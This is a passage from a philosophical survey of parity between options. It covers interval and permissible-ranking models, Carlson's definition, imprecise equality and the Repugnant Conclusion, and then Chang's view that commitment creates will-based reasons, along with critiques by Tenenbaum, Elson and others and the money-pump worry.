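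She then asks whether any other rule for comparing intervals would work better. She assumes that "better than" is transitive, that parity is symmetric, that no two of the four relations can hold at once, and that we can slightly improve either of two options on a par without making it better than the other. She also assumes that a higher interval that doesn't overlap a lower one is better, that only identical intervals are equally good, and that flipping the picture upside down changes "better" to "worse". At one stage of the proof, 46 rules remain. The assumptions about transitivity and flipping rule out all but four, and three of those violate the assumption about small improvements.

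Chang calls the remaining rule the "Pareto Interval Rule". Under this rule, one option is better than another if the top and bottom of its interval are both at least as high as the other's and the intervals are not identical. Two options are on a par only when one interval extends beyond the other at both ends, as 2 to 9 extends beyond 4 to 8.

Even this rule has a consequence that Chang finds doubtful. Suppose that apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par in tastiness. It seems possible that a cocktail of any two of them would taste better than either juice on its own, but not better than the third, which tastes quite different. Intervals can't represent this:

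1. If the juices are on a par, their intervals must fit inside one another. Suppose apple has 1 to 10, orange 3 to 8, and pineapple 5 to 6.
2. A cocktail that is better than both apple and pineapple must have a top of at least 10 and a bottom of at least 5.
3. Any such cocktail is also better than orange juice, because its top is above 8 and its bottom is above 3.

The same thing happens with any other numbers, because one of the three intervals always lies between the other two. Chang concludes that if such a trio is possible, no reasonable interval model can represent parity. The proof therefore depends on a judgement about cases, and someone who thinks that a good enough apple and pineapple cocktail would have to be better than orange juice can keep the interval model. But Chang needs only one such trio, and such trios don't seem hard to find. A flat with a short commute and a garden could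 be better than both the near flat and the large flat without being better than the one beside the sea.

The intervals fail because the Pareto Interval Rule in effect uses only two rankings, one by the tops of the options' intervals and one by the bottoms. One option is better than another only if neither ranking puts it lower and at least one puts it higher. The juice example needs at least three rankings, and three are enough if each puts a different juice above the cocktail of the other two.

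Gert has since accepted that his first model had serious formal problems. He has offered an improved interval model, which he derives from an account of practical rationality based on people's responses. He now regards his view, Chang's and Rabinowicz's as supporting one another.

### Permissible rankings

In *Value Relations*, Rabinowicz keeps Gert's distinction between required and permitted preferences but replaces the intervals with whole rankings. A person can permissibly rank careers in many ways, and how two careers compare depends on what the permissible rankings have in common.

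| What the permissible rankings do | How A and B compare |
|---|---|
| All of them put A higher | A is better |
| All of them put B higher | A is worse |
| All of them put A and B level | A and B are equally good |
| Some put A higher and others put B higher | A and B are on a par |
| None of them ranks A against B at all | A and B are incomparable |

The table is based on a theory of value on which the better option is the one we ought to prefer, so if we may prefer either, neither is better.

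The weightings that illustrated vagueness can also illustrate this model if each one represents a permissible preference instead of a way of making "better" precise. Pay can again count for anything from 40 to 60 per cent. Law still scores 8 for pay and 4 for interest, while music scores 4 for pay and 8 for interest. A slightly improved legal career scores 8.5 and 4.2, and an outstanding one scores 10 and 6.

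| Weight given to pay | Legal career | Musical career | Slightly improved legal career | Outstanding legal career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.60 | 6.40 | 5.92 | 7.60 |
| 50% | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.35 | 8.00 |
| 60% | 6.40 | 5.60 | 6.78 | 8.40 |

The ordinary legal career and the musical career are on a par, because some weightings favour one and some the other. The slightly improved legal career is better than the ordinary one on every weighting, but still on a par with the musical career. The outstanding legal career is better than all the others.

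Intervals also omit which weightings produce which scores. In the example, law does well on the weightings on which music does badly, yet the ordinary legal career and the musical career both score between 5.6 and 6.4. Judged by their intervals alone, the two would be equally good, and the slightly improved legal career, which scores between 5.92 and 6.78, would be better than the musical one.

On Chang's own account, the covering value fixes how much pay and interest count, whereas on Rabinowicz's, parity comes from our freedom to weigh them differently. Chang calls his model the most detailed one that makes room for parity, but she points out in her paper on Parfit that it depends on a view of value we might reject. That view explains what is good by what we ought to prefer, which would be circular if what is good explains what we ought to prefer.

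Someone who agrees with Raz that a person may choose either of two incomparable careers will object to the model for a different reason. If that person may also prefer either career, the model classifies the careers as on a par, because it reserves "incomparable" for pairs that nobody may rank. This distinguishes parity from incomparability clearly, but Chang and Raz disagree about a different distinction. Raz could accept the whole table and still ask why two options should count as comparable when it is permissible to prefer either one.

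### How close is an option to being better?

Hard choices don't all seem equally hard. In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) think that neither Einstein nor Bach was more of a genius than the other. Favouring Einstein is a little easier against Chopin and easier still against Schumann, and he was obviously a greater genius than the mediocre Salieri of the film *Amadeus*. They suggest that Einstein comes closer to being better at each step because more of the permissible rankings put him first.

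They call this closeness a degree of commensurability. They use "incommensurable" for any pair on which the permissible rankings disagree, including those classed as on a par in the table above. In the simplest version, the degree to which A approaches being better than B is the proportion of permissible rankings that put A higher. If that proportion is close to but below 100 per cent, A is "almost better" than B.

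In the careers example, the ordinary legal career is ahead of the musical one on half of the permitted weightings, those that give pay more than 50 per cent. The slightly improved legal career is ahead on 71 per cent of them, those that give pay more than about 45.8 per cent. If parity comes in degrees, the careers in a zone of parity do not all have the same status, which gives believers in parity a reply to Broome's argument from gradation.

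But the exact figures mean very little, because they depend on how we describe the weightings. We could equally well describe a weighting by the ratio of pay's weight to interest's, which here runs from two-thirds to one and a half. The slightly improved legal career is then ahead over 79 per cent of the range, and even the ordinary one over 60 per cent. Hájek and Rabinowicz allow some rankings to count for more than others, and they choose the measure that best fits our judgements about how the options compare. They don't treat the numbers as real. The degrees therefore represent our sense that one option comes close to being better, and we can't use them to check whether that sense is correct.

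These degrees also leave out how much two options differ, because each ranking records only which option comes first. A career that scores 6.1 for pay and 5.9 for interest is nearly identical to one that scores 5.9 and 6.1, yet half of the weightings favour each, just as with the ordinary legal career and the musical one. This omission matters to Chang, who holds that the differences between options on a par can be larger or smaller. She suggests that we could rank these differences, so that the difference in creativity between Mozart and Michelangelo might be smaller than the one between Mozart and Talentlessi. Two such differences might themselves be on a par.

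Hájek and Rabinowicz accept that a defender of vagueness could take over their whole model by treating the permissible rankings as sharpenings. "Almost better" would then become "almost definitely better". So being able to model parity this way is no evidence that parity exists. Hájek and Rabinowicz prefer their own reading because they think people may weigh considerations differently within certain limits. Both sides can use the table of careers, but they disagree about whether its rows stand for permissible rankings or sharpenings.

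### Defining parity by "better than"

Carlson's own proposal does not mention preferences or choices. He takes "better than" as understood and defines parity from it. First, Carlson calls X "almost better" than Y if X is not better than Y and at least one of these conditions holds:

- everything better than X is also better than Y
- everything worse than Y is also worse than X

This has nothing to do with the proportion of rankings that put X higher, although the label is the same. Two options are then on a par if neither is better than the other and there is some third item that meets one of two conditions:

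- it is better than one of them and almost better than the other
- it is worse than one of them, and the other is almost better than it

Suppose legal salaries rise in whole dollars, and $90,000 is the highest salary at which the legal career is not better than the musical one. Suppose also that any other improvement to the $90,000 legal career would make it better than the musical one. The $90,000 legal career is then almost better than the musical one and definitely better than the same legal career at $80,000. So the $80,000 legal career and the musical career are on a par. Equally good careers would not pass the test, because anything better than one would be better than the other.

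The definition gives parity the three formal features that Chang ascribes to it. It also implies, somewhat surprisingly, that the $90,000 career is on a par with the musical career, even though everything better than the $90,000 career is also better than the musical career.

Carlson claims only that this is what parity would be, not that there are any cases of it. But the legal and musical careers would pass his test even if Raz were right, because a legal career that paid enough would still be better than the musical one, and one that paid slightly less would not. To show that options which pass the test are comparable, Carlson relies on a strengthened version of Chang's chaining argument. The $90,001 legal career is better than the musical one, so the two are comparable. The $90,000 career pays only a dollar less, so it is presumably comparable with the musical one too, and so on down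 to $80,000.

Carlson admits that someone committed to the trichotomy thesis will reject even the first step. He thinks the step is made more plausible by the fact that any improvement to the $90,000 career, however small and in whatever respect, would make it better than the musical one. But someone who believes in incomparability could reply that we should expect this at the edge of a range of incomparable careers. The definition therefore has the same weakness as the chaining argument, and Carlson accepts that if that argument fails, there is no obvious way to show that options which pass his test are comparable.

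### Clumps, rough equality and imprecise equality

Other philosophers have tried to treat hard cases as something like equality. Nien-hê Hsieh suggests that values can be "clumpy", as letter grades are. Two careers are equally good if they belong to the same clump, even if one pays slightly better.

Chang objects that this isn't equality in the usual sense, because the better-paid legal career would be better than the ordinary one, but both would be exactly as good as the musical career. Hsieh seems to reply that comparisons have different degrees of precision. Two legal careers can differ on a precise comparison, while a legal career and a musical one are equal on a rougher one. Chang thinks this would stop us from combining comparisons of different precision. We can compare two composers more precisely than a composer and a sculptor, but if Mozart is more creative than Salieri, and Salieri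 is more creative than the sculptor Talentlessi, then Mozart is more creative than Talentlessi.

Hsieh could answer this second objection if the rough clumps contain the precise ones, as the grade B contains B plus and B minus. Mozart would then be in at least as high a rough clump as Salieri, and Talentlessi in a lower one, so the inference would be valid. But Chang's first objection remains. If we know that one of the legal careers is better than the other, we have no reason to ignore this when we compare them with a career in music.

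James Griffin's "rough equality" is harder to classify. According to Chang, Griffin thinks that we should treat roughly equal options as we treat equal ones, and she later suspected that he had indeterminacy in mind. In everyday use, "roughly equal" doesn't describe a fourth relation. As Carlson points out, a defender of the trichotomy thesis can say that when two things are roughly equal, either they are exactly equal or one is slightly better, and therefore better.

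Parfit's imprecise equality is closer to parity. He asked whether Proust and Keats must be either exactly equally great writers or one greater than the other, and answered that there could not be such precision even in principle. According to Chang, he sometimes said in conversation that there are six relations, a precise and an imprecise version each of better, worse and equal.

Chang argues that the third pair does not match the other two. If Proust is imprecisely better than some minor poet, he is still better than the poet, though not by any exact amount. But if Proust and Keats are imprecisely equal, they are not equal, because a slightly greater novelist than Proust might still be no better than Keats. If Proust and Keats were equal, any novelist greater than Proust would be better than Keats. So anyone who believes in imprecise equality already accepts a relation other than better,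 worse and equal.

Parfit could avoid this by calling the third relation "equal or imprecisely equal". That would keep the number of relations at three, but only by grouping two very different relations together.

Parfit also thought that two things very different in kind could not be precisely equal, but Chang thinks they might be. If your enjoyment of drinks doesn't vary by very fine degrees, you might enjoy coffee with whiskey exactly as much as coffee with chocolate, so that any noticeable improvement to one would make it the more enjoyable. If Chang is right, two very different things can stand in any of four relations. The disagreement is small, and Parfit's belief in imprecise equality doesn't depend on it.

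### The Repugnant Conclusion

Imprecise equality and parity come apart most clearly in population ethics. Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that an enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller population of people with excellent lives. One argument for it, the Continuum Argument, goes as follows:

1. Start with a large population of people who all have excellent lives.
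2. A much larger population, in which everyone's life is only slightly less good, seems better.
3. Repeat the second step until everyone's life is barely worth living.
4. Since "better than" is transitive, the last population is better than the first.

In 2016 Parfit replied that many of these steps lead to a population that is only imprecisely equal to the one before, so the chain of improvements breaks. Chang traces his reply to an older view, that a population with a certain quality of life can be so good that no number of people with even slightly worse lives would be as good. That older view is hard to believe. Parfit's version requires only that no number of people with slightly worse lives would be better, and allows that some of these populations are imprecisely equal to the first.

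Chang thinks this is still too strong. Suppose the lives are upper-middle-class. The claim would then be that no number of people with comfortable middle-class lives, even an infinite number, could be better than any of the upper-middle-class populations, and she doubts that. She prefers to say that neighbouring populations are on a par at some point in the series, which also breaks the chain. A huge middle-class population could then be better than some populations in the zone of parity.

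The two solutions are closer than this suggests. Hájek and Rabinowicz point out that at some steps the next population must not be better, however large we make it. Otherwise, a defender of the Repugnant Conclusion can add people until it is better and continue to the next step. So Chang too needs at least one population that no number of people with slightly worse lives could improve on. No number of people with much worse lives could improve on it either, because the same number of people with slightly worse lives would be better. That is very close to the claim she hoped to avoid, though she can deny it of many other populations and doesn't have to say that populations further down the series are worse.

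A single break in the chain is also not enough if, as Parfit believed, the last population is worse than the first. Suppose that only the step from the tenth population to the eleventh is not an improvement. Then the tenth is better than the first, the first is better than the last, and the last is better than the eleventh. So the tenth is better than the eleventh, and the two are not on a par. Toby Handfield has shown that the inconsistency disappears if the chain breaks at least twice.

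Neither parity nor imprecise equality explains why each step looks like an improvement. If neighbouring populations were on a par in the way that Bach and Einstein are, we would expect people to feel torn, or to make different mistakes from one another. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that each population is better or almost better than the one before, and that we don't notice the difference between better and almost better. They illustrate this with four populations that spend their lives listening to Bach, Strauss, Kenny G and the local army band respectively. Each population is much larger than the one before but listens to worse music. The permissible rankings differ on where music turns into muzak, and no number of extra listeners makes up for that change.

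| Place | Muzak starts with the army band | Muzak starts with Kenny G | Muzak starts with Strauss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Kenny G | Strauss | Bach |
| Second | Strauss | Bach | Army band |
| Third | Bach | Army band | Kenny G |
| Fourth | Army band | Kenny G | Strauss |

Two of the three rankings put Strauss above Bach, two put Kenny G above Strauss, and two put the army band above Kenny G, but all three put Bach above the army band. The majorities can be larger in a longer series. With 101 populations and 100 rankings, each population can be above the one before it in 99 of the rankings, even though the first is above the last in all 100. So a series of steps, each almost an improvement, can end in something definitely worse.

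This explains very well why the argument is tempting. But each of the three rankings contains a point where a slight drop in quality outweighs any number of additional people, and such a point made the older view hard to believe. Hájek and Rabinowicz accept that they need these thresholds if every permissible ranking is transitive and has no gaps. They have replaced one threshold with many, and each may seem as arbitrary as the original.

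In *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) regard the idea of degrees as an advance on Parfit, but argue that using it to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion has serious drawbacks. One reason is that another step-by-step argument leads to the same conclusion from weaker and more compelling assumptions.

### Does a definition show that parity is not basic?

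Chang argues that parity can be a fourth relation even if we can define it in other terms. A definition would rule this out only if it told us what parity is. We could pick out red as the colour that is not blue, green, orange and so on, but being red doesn't consist in not being those other colours. Similarly, we can describe parity as being comparable but neither better, worse nor equally good, just as we can describe "better" as being comparable but neither worse, equally good nor on a par.

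These two descriptions differ, however, because the description of "better" uses "worse", which is just "better" with the options reversed. Parity and equality are both symmetric, so we can't use them to determine which of two options is better. "Better than" therefore does seem to have a kind of priority, which Carlson's definition uses.

But we can plausibly define equality from "better than" too, by saying that two things are equally good if exactly the same things are better than each of them and exactly the same things are worse. If parity is not a genuine relation because we can define it from "better than", then neither is equality, which a defender of the trichotomy thesis will not want to accept.

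Chang calls her four relations "basic" in the sense that together they exhaust the ways of being comparable, and a relation can be basic in this sense even if it can be defined. Rabinowicz's model threatens the claim that the four are exhaustive more directly than any definition does. In his model, a permissible ranking can put A above B, put B above A, put them level or leave them unranked. Any of 15 combinations of these results might occur among the permissible rankings of a pair. Carlson reports that Rabinowicz distinguishes 14 relations besides incomparability, and that seven of them imply full comparability.

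Some of the seven are not on Chang's list. Suppose two flats are identical except that one has a small balcony, and it is permissible either to care slightly about balconies or not to care at all. The flat with the balcony is then not better, because we may be indifferent between the two, and the flats are not equally good, because we may prefer the one with the balcony. They are not on a par in Rabinowicz's sense either, because no permissible ranking favours the flat without it.

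Chang could say that the flat with the balcony is better, and that anyone who doesn't care about the balcony is overlooking something. She could also accept a fifth relation, and the trichotomy thesis would still be false.

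## What may a rational agent do when options are on a par?

Suppose a student could become either a lawyer or a philosopher. Law would give her the financial security she craves, philosophy would give her intellectual excitement, and after long thought she concludes that the two careers are on a par. Elson, in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, notes that we have two conflicting reactions to such cases. Either career seems acceptable, since neither is worse than the other. Yet most of us would keep thinking about which to choose rather than roll a die.

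If a student's reasons favour neither of two careers, more thinking seems pointless and her choice seems arbitrary. Chang answers that the student can give herself a reason she didn't have before. This answer came some years after an attempt to explain what we mean when we tell someone that she may choose either option.

### Three senses of "permissible"

In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang bases her three senses of "rationally permissible" on an imagined function that takes two options and returns what a person should rationally choose. If the options are equally good, it permits either without conditions. If they are incomparable, it returns nothing, so neither choice is a mistake, but only because rationality doesn't apply to the choice. If they are on a par, it permits either only under certain assumptions about the person's other choices.

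The flats illustrate the third sense. Someone who holds an offer on the cheaper version of the near flat may exchange it for the large flat, because the two are on a par. But she may not then exchange the large flat for the more expensive version of the near flat, although those two are also on a par, because she would end up paying ten pounds a month more for the same home. If she had never held the cheaper offer, the second exchange would have been permissible. If the flats were all equally good, she could make any series of exchanges, because she would always end up with something as good as she started with.

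Boot doubts that this separates parity from incomparability. Chang herself accepts that parity could be a real relation without a practical role of its own. Parfit, for instance, thought we should treat imprecisely equal options just as we treat incomparable ones.

Jitendranath (2024) argues in *Optimization and Beyond* that a person cannot make a rationally justified choice when an incomplete ranking keeps her from identifying a best option. Whether this applies to the student depends on whether options on a par count as ranked, and Chang would say that they do.

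The third sense of "permissible" limits what a person may do after an earlier choice, but does not guide the earlier choice itself. The student has never chosen between careers before, so on the 2005 account she may take either one. Chang ends that article by claiming that without parity we could not each be the distinct agents we are, rationally caring about different things in different ways, but leaves the argument for another occasion.

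### Commitment

*Hard Choices* contains a version of that argument. Chang first asks how we should respond to each way two options can relate. If they are equally good, we should pick one, and may do so by flipping a coin. If they are incomparable, we can only "plump" for one, which is just as arbitrary as picking but lies outside practical reason. Her example is Sartre's young man, who must either join the Free French or stay with his mother. In Sartre's view, no reasons or values exist for him before he chooses.

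If two options are on a par, Chang thinks we should either commit to one or drift into one. To explain commitment, she divides reasons by their source. "Given" reasons come from facts outside the will, such as how well a career pays or how far it would satisfy a person's desires. "Will-based" reasons come from the will itself. For the student, commitment works as follows:

1. She considers her given reasons and finds that the two careers are on a par.
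2. She puts her will behind a feature of one career, the intellectual excitement of philosophy.
3. The excitement was already a given reason to become a philosopher. It now becomes a second, will-based reason as well, because her will is a second source.
4. When she takes both kinds of reason into account, she may have most reason to become a philosopher.

Chang calls this view Hybrid Voluntarism. It offers an explanation of why people who find a choice very hard sometimes conclude that they have most reason to take one of the options, even though they have learned nothing new about either.

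Chang understands commitment as a private act. You can commit to building a life with George even if he has only been a casual fling and doesn't know about your commitment. A promise, by contrast, would require George to take it up, and would trigger a given reason to do what you have led him to expect. A commitment also doesn't bind you in the future. If you find the next moment that you can't put yourself behind his needs and interests, the commitment is over. You may still face costs, such as alimony if you have married him in the meantime.

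### Drifting

The student may also drift into one of the careers, choosing it intentionally but without putting herself behind any of its features. She might choose philosophy because it is the path of least resistance or because it will please her parents. Chang regards drifting as rational because a drifter doesn't act against her given reasons.

The student may end up in the same seminar room whether she commits or drifts, but she will have different reasons when she gets there.

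| | She commits to the excitement of philosophy | She drifts into philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Her given reasons | On a par | On a par |
| Her will-based reasons | One in favour of philosophy | None |
| What she has most reason to do | Philosophy | Neither career rather than the other |

Suppose a law firm now offers her slightly more money and nothing else changes. As in the small-improvement argument, the extra money leaves her given reasons on a par. She still has most reason to stay if she committed to philosophy, but if she drifted into it, she has no more reason to stay than to leave.

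This is what Chang means when she says that we make ourselves who we are in hard choices. Another student with the same given reasons might commit to the security of law, and would then have most reason to become a lawyer. The two students would differ in their "rational identity", which is a matter of what each has reason to do and not only of temperament or habits. Because parity doesn't depend on how much is at stake, Chang thinks we can also shape ourselves by choosing a hairstyle or a toaster oven.

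The claim fits people who commit to an option better than it fits people who drift into one. Chang says that drifting also makes someone the particular agent she is. But a student who drifts into law and one who drifts into philosophy start with the same reasons and, at least at first, keep them. Their lives will differ, but they would differ just as much if each student had tossed a coin.

Chang also argues that without will-based reasons, we would only discover and obey our reasons, and, following Kant, she says this would make us slaves to them. That seems too strong. If the student's given reasons allow either career, they leave her free to choose, and on Raz's view her will does the choosing. Chang wants the student to have a further freedom, to settle which career she has most reason to pursue, but it isn't obvious that lacking this freedom would make her a slave.

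### Could a commitment justify anything?

Chang holds that will-based reasons make a difference only when the given reasons leave options on a par. A murderer therefore cannot create most reason to kill by committing to murder, because murder is not on a par with leaving someone alone. Similarly, a commitment to damp could not make the basement a better choice than the near flat. Chang raises the murderer's case as a problem for Kantians who hold that the will is the only source of practical reasons.

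Elson compares the given reasons to the fences of a playground. They limit what we may choose, and within those limits it is up to us which reasons are strongest. He accepts that this keeps us from justifying murder. But it doesn't answer philosophers who doubt that we can create even trivial reasons in this way. If I promise you £10, I have a new reason to pay you, but only because the promise changed the facts. Chang thinks the student can change how strongly the excitement of philosophy counts as a reason, even though philosophy is exactly as exciting as before.

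Chang summarises her argument for this power roughly as follows:

1. We can't explain the commitments in question as beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions or plans. They involve willing something to be a reason.
2. Anyone who wills something to be a reason presupposes that this can succeed, just as anyone who stipulates the meaning of a word presupposes that the word can acquire that meaning.
3. It is very implausible that some principle independent of the will gives us reasons on condition that we do something that presupposes we can create them.
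4. So if commitments change our reasons, they do so by creating reasons, not by triggering given ones.

The conclusion holds only if commitments can change our reasons, which a critic can deny. People who cast spells presuppose that spells can work, but that is no evidence that they do. The first step is also questionable, since much of what the student does when she commits looks like forming a firm intention.

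The comparison with stipulation is awkward for Chang too. Against the vagueness view, she argued that stipulating that banking is better than interior design does not settle which career is better. A defender of vagueness may ask why willing should succeed where stipulating fails. Chang can reply that a stipulation only changes what a word means, whereas a commitment changes a person's reasons, even though the careers are still on a par in the respects that person first considered. This reply is consistent, but it assumes that commitments create reasons.

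Chang's criticism of Raz raises a similar difficulty. Raz thinks that someone choosing between a pear and a banana that are incomparable can rationally take the pear because she wants it. Chang objects that if the want matters to the choice, we have already counted it, and if it doesn't, bringing it in changes the question. But the student had also already counted the excitement of philosophy when she found the careers on a par. Chang answers that one fact can be two reasons if it has two sources, so the student isn't counting the same reason twice. Again, this helps only if the will is a source of reasons.

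Chang mentions neurological work by Nakao and colleagues, who report that brain activity differs between following external reasons and choosing by an internal activity such as willing. This suggests that there are two ways of choosing, which Raz could accept, but it can't show whether the second way creates reasons.

Even if commitments do create reasons, they seem better suited to choices about one's own life than to choices made for someone else. Most of Chang's examples concern a person's own career, partner or projects. The family court judge in the earlier example, who finds the aunt's home and the grandmother's home on a par, could perhaps commit to the value of growing up among other children. But the child will live with the result, and it is hard to see why the judge's act of will should give anyone more reason to send him to his aunt.

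### What guides the commitment?

Tenenbaum (2024), in *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, asks how we could deliberate about which commitment to make. Suppose a given reason settled that the student should commit to excitement rather than security. Then philosophy would have been the better choice from the start, and the careers would not have been on a par. A reason she had created herself wouldn't help either, because we could ask what guided her in creating it. So nothing seems to guide her commitment, which makes it look a lot like picking.

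Chang could reply that explanation has to stop somewhere. We don't ask for a further reason why pleasure is a reason to eat a dessert, so perhaps we shouldn't ask for one when a reason comes from the will. But the student chooses what to commit to, and nobody chooses whether pleasure is a reason. So it is fair to ask her why she committed to excitement, and on Chang's theory she can't cite anything that favours it over security.

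A better reply is that committing to a career gives someone a new reason, while picking one leaves her reasons unchanged. This is a real difference if the theory is true, but it doesn't make the original choice less arbitrary. Suppose the student tosses a coin, it lands on philosophy, and she then commits wholeheartedly to intellectual excitement. She ends up with the same will-based reason as a student who committed after a week of reflection.

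A commitment lasts only as long as the student can keep her will behind it, so the new reason can't explain why she should stick with philosophy on a morning when she no longer feels able to. The new reason also isn't the only possible explanation of why she doesn't reopen the question every day. Tenenbaum quotes Broome's principle that rationality requires us to keep an intention unless something cancels it or we reconsider. If that is right, an ordinary intention can make her choice stable without giving her a new reason.

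Tenenbaum claims only that will-based reasons don't explain what we are doing when we deliberate about such choices, not that such reasons are impossible. Chang returned to the topic in *What's So Hard about Hard Choices?* (2024), and Tenenbaum replied to her in *The Hard Things about Hard Choices?* (2024).

### Tossing a coin

In *Hard Choices*, Chang holds that it would be "intrinsically irrational" to choose between the legal and philosophical careers by flipping a coin. Her claim is that parity, unlike equality, never by itself makes a coin flip sensible. The word "intrinsically" allows that a coin flip may be sensible for other reasons, for example if both offers expire in a minute or two siblings have to divide two heirlooms fairly.

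Most people would be uneasy about choosing a career by tossing a coin, but parity is not the only possible explanation. They may not be sure that the careers really are on a par, or they may think that important decisions deserve more care. We can test these explanations by changing how much is at stake. On Chang's view, lemon sorbet and apple pie are on a par in tastiness, but tossing a coin to choose between them would not seem irrational. And a patient choosing between two surgeons who were exactly as good as each other might well be reluctant to toss a coin. So the unease seems to come from the stakes rather than from parity.

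Drifting makes the claim even harder to defend. If the student may take up law because it is the path of least resistance, it is unclear why she may not do so because a coin landed heads. In both cases she chooses intentionally without putting herself behind either career. Chang could count tossing a coin as a way of drifting, but then she must permit it, and parity and equality no longer call for such different responses. Chang could also say that someone who tosses a coin treats the options as equal when they aren't. But the student might toss it knowing that the careers are not equally good and that a better-paid legal job would not have settled the matter.

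Another question is why the will should be able to create reasons only when options are on a par, and not when they are equally good. Chang allows that coffee with whiskey and coffee with chocolate might be exactly equally good, and someone who can commit to the excitement of philosophy can presumably commit to chocolate too. *Hard Choices* sets aside the details of when will-based reasons can arise, and says only that parity is special because it lets us make it true that we have most reason to do one thing.

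Other philosophers are more tolerant of arbitrary choice. *Hard Choices and Ultimate Ends* (Costella 2024) argues that when we face a hard choice, we must not plump for an option but may pick one. On this view, the widespread feeling that we mustn't choose arbitrarily is half right, because morality and our being agents constrain how we may decide but don't rule out picking. This seems closer to what we ordinarily think about the desserts, and it still allows us to criticise someone who treats her career as if nothing mattered.

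### Why go on deliberating?

If picking is permissible, we need to explain why people keep deliberating after they conclude that neither option is better. Chang used this continued deliberation in a 2009 article to support her view of the will. As Elson reconstructs her argument, we often think it is rational to keep deliberating, although doing so would waste time if the options were equally good. On this reconstruction, the best explanation is that we are using the time to create reasons.

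Elson objects that we also deliberate rationally when one option is clearly ahead. Before a trip to Texas, he found what seemed to be the best travel insurance, then kept searching price-comparison websites. He expected to buy the same policy anyway, and did. The extra searching made it more likely that he had found the best one, and reassured him that he wasn't making a costly mistake. But it would make no sense for him to deliberate over every banana in a supermarket, even if he would go home with slightly better ones. How long we should deliberate depends on the benefits of deliberating and the time and effort it takes, and nobody creates a reason in either case.

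This explains a good deal, but perhaps not everything. Tenenbaum describes Mary, an academic who has advised many colleagues on whether to retire early. She has always found that retiring and continuing to work were on a par for them, and she has no reason to think her own case is different. When she has to decide for herself, she is practically certain that both options are permissible, yet it would be bizarre for her to choose one without any thought. She will think about her grandchild, her students and her savings, just as she would if she had no idea how the options compared, whereas people who double-check a decision tend to look for slips in their calculations or unreliable sources.

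Such choices are hard partly for emotional reasons. Someone who has to choose between visiting an ailing aunt and helping a brother with his newborn will have regrets either way. But deciding to give up an arm to save your life is also painful, even though the right choice is obvious. According to Tenenbaum, Chrisoula Andreou's *Incommensurability and Hardness* (2024) argues compellingly that choices can be hard in this way even when one option is better. If so, the anguish of a hard choice is not evidence that parity calls for a special response such as commitment.

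Tenenbaum's own explanation of Mary's deliberation rests on his "Kantian condition", that acting rationally means making the right choice for the right reasons. He illustrates it with a menu on which only taste and health matter. The asparagus soup is tasty and healthy, the raw broccoli is healthier but not tasty, and the cheese soufflé is tastier but not healthy. You may choose the soup because it is both tasty and healthy, but choosing it only because it is tasty is a mistake, since the soufflé is tastier. So whether the soup is a permissible choice depends on why you choose it.

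The same is true of retirement. Suppose Mary retires early to live near her family in Minnesota, but has overlooked new rules that would let her work from there on full pay. Her reason for retiring is then a bad one. Writing a novel might have been a good reason, since even under the new rules she would have too little time to write. From her experience with her colleagues, she learned only that there was some good way of choosing each option. She has to deliberate to find out whether her own way of choosing is a good one.

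Tenenbaum admits that he has no conclusive argument for the Kantian condition. He appeals to the case of Jeri, who leaves every decision about work and marriage to an excellent planner and never learns the planner's reasons. Most of us would agree that something has gone badly wrong in Jeri's life, even if each decision is correct. One might object that Mary hadn't described her options in enough detail. Once she considers working from Minnesota as a separate option, it may turn out to be better than retiring there. Tenenbaum replies that a list of every such option would quickly become unmanageable.

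Tenenbaum's account gives deliberation a purpose without will-based reasons, but it doesn't always lead to a single answer. Mary may find a good reason to retire and write her novel and an equally defensible reason to stay with her students. She then has to choose between them, and nothing in his account prevents her from picking one.

He does see some truth in the idea that our choices create reasons. If Mary retires to write, she will have to decide what sort of novel to write and when to work on it, and each decision will affect what she should do next. The student who becomes a philosopher will acquire projects, pupils and half-finished papers, and these will give her reasons to turn down the law firm whether she committed to philosophy or drifted into it. Chang would call these given reasons. They may account for much of how a choice of career changes what a person has reason to do,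 and acquiring them takes no special power of the will.

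## Does parity lead to bad sequences of choices or bad gambles?

A single choice between two options on a par may be harmless, but making several such choices in a row can cause problems, as can choosing between gambles whose prizes are on a par.

### Paying more for the same flat

For example, in the exchanges of flats described earlier, a woman gives up the discounted near flat for the large one, and then the large one for the near flat at its usual rent. She ends up paying ten pounds a month more for the same home. Yet each exchange is between flats on a par, so neither breaks the rule that you may choose any option that is no worse than the alternatives.

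The losses can also mount up through a cycle of trades, which Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. In the case of the flats, she swaps the near flat for the large one, pays a small fee to add a parking space, swaps the large flat with parking for the near flat, and begins again. Each round costs her the fee and leaves her with the flat she started with.

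Philosophers call someone in this position a money pump. The original example involved circular preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells a 1955 story about a new professor who can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers assistant to full because it pays much more. But he prefers associate to assistant, and full to associate, because each gives him more prestige for slightly less money. The dean charges him $20 for every switch, and after three switches he has his first offer back and is $60 poorer. Gustafsson credits the two-step version, which doesn't involve circular preferences, to Chang (1997).

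The woman with the flats is better off than the professor. He prefers every switch to staying put, whereas she can stop after one exchange, having just swapped one good flat for another. So Gustafsson accepts that the two-step version is a poor way to swindle someone. But Gustafsson thinks that if she knows both offers are coming and accepts both, she has been irrational, and at least one of her choices must have been irrational too.

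Rabinowicz disagrees, according to Gustafsson, because a permissible ranking that gives most weight to space supports the first exchange, and one that gives most weight to the commute supports the second. No permissible ranking supports both exchanges, so the sequence is irrational although neither exchange is. Gustafsson objects that people choose one step at a time, so a requirement on the whole sequence gives them no guidance if no single step can violate it. If we answer that the second exchange is wrong because it completes a bad sequence, we accept that one of the steps is irrational.

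### Letting past choices count

That answer suggests a rule against choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Under this rule, once she has given up the discounted near flat, she may keep the large flat but may not take the near flat at full rent. This is one way to spell out Chang's suggestion that which of two options on a par we may choose depends on our other choices.

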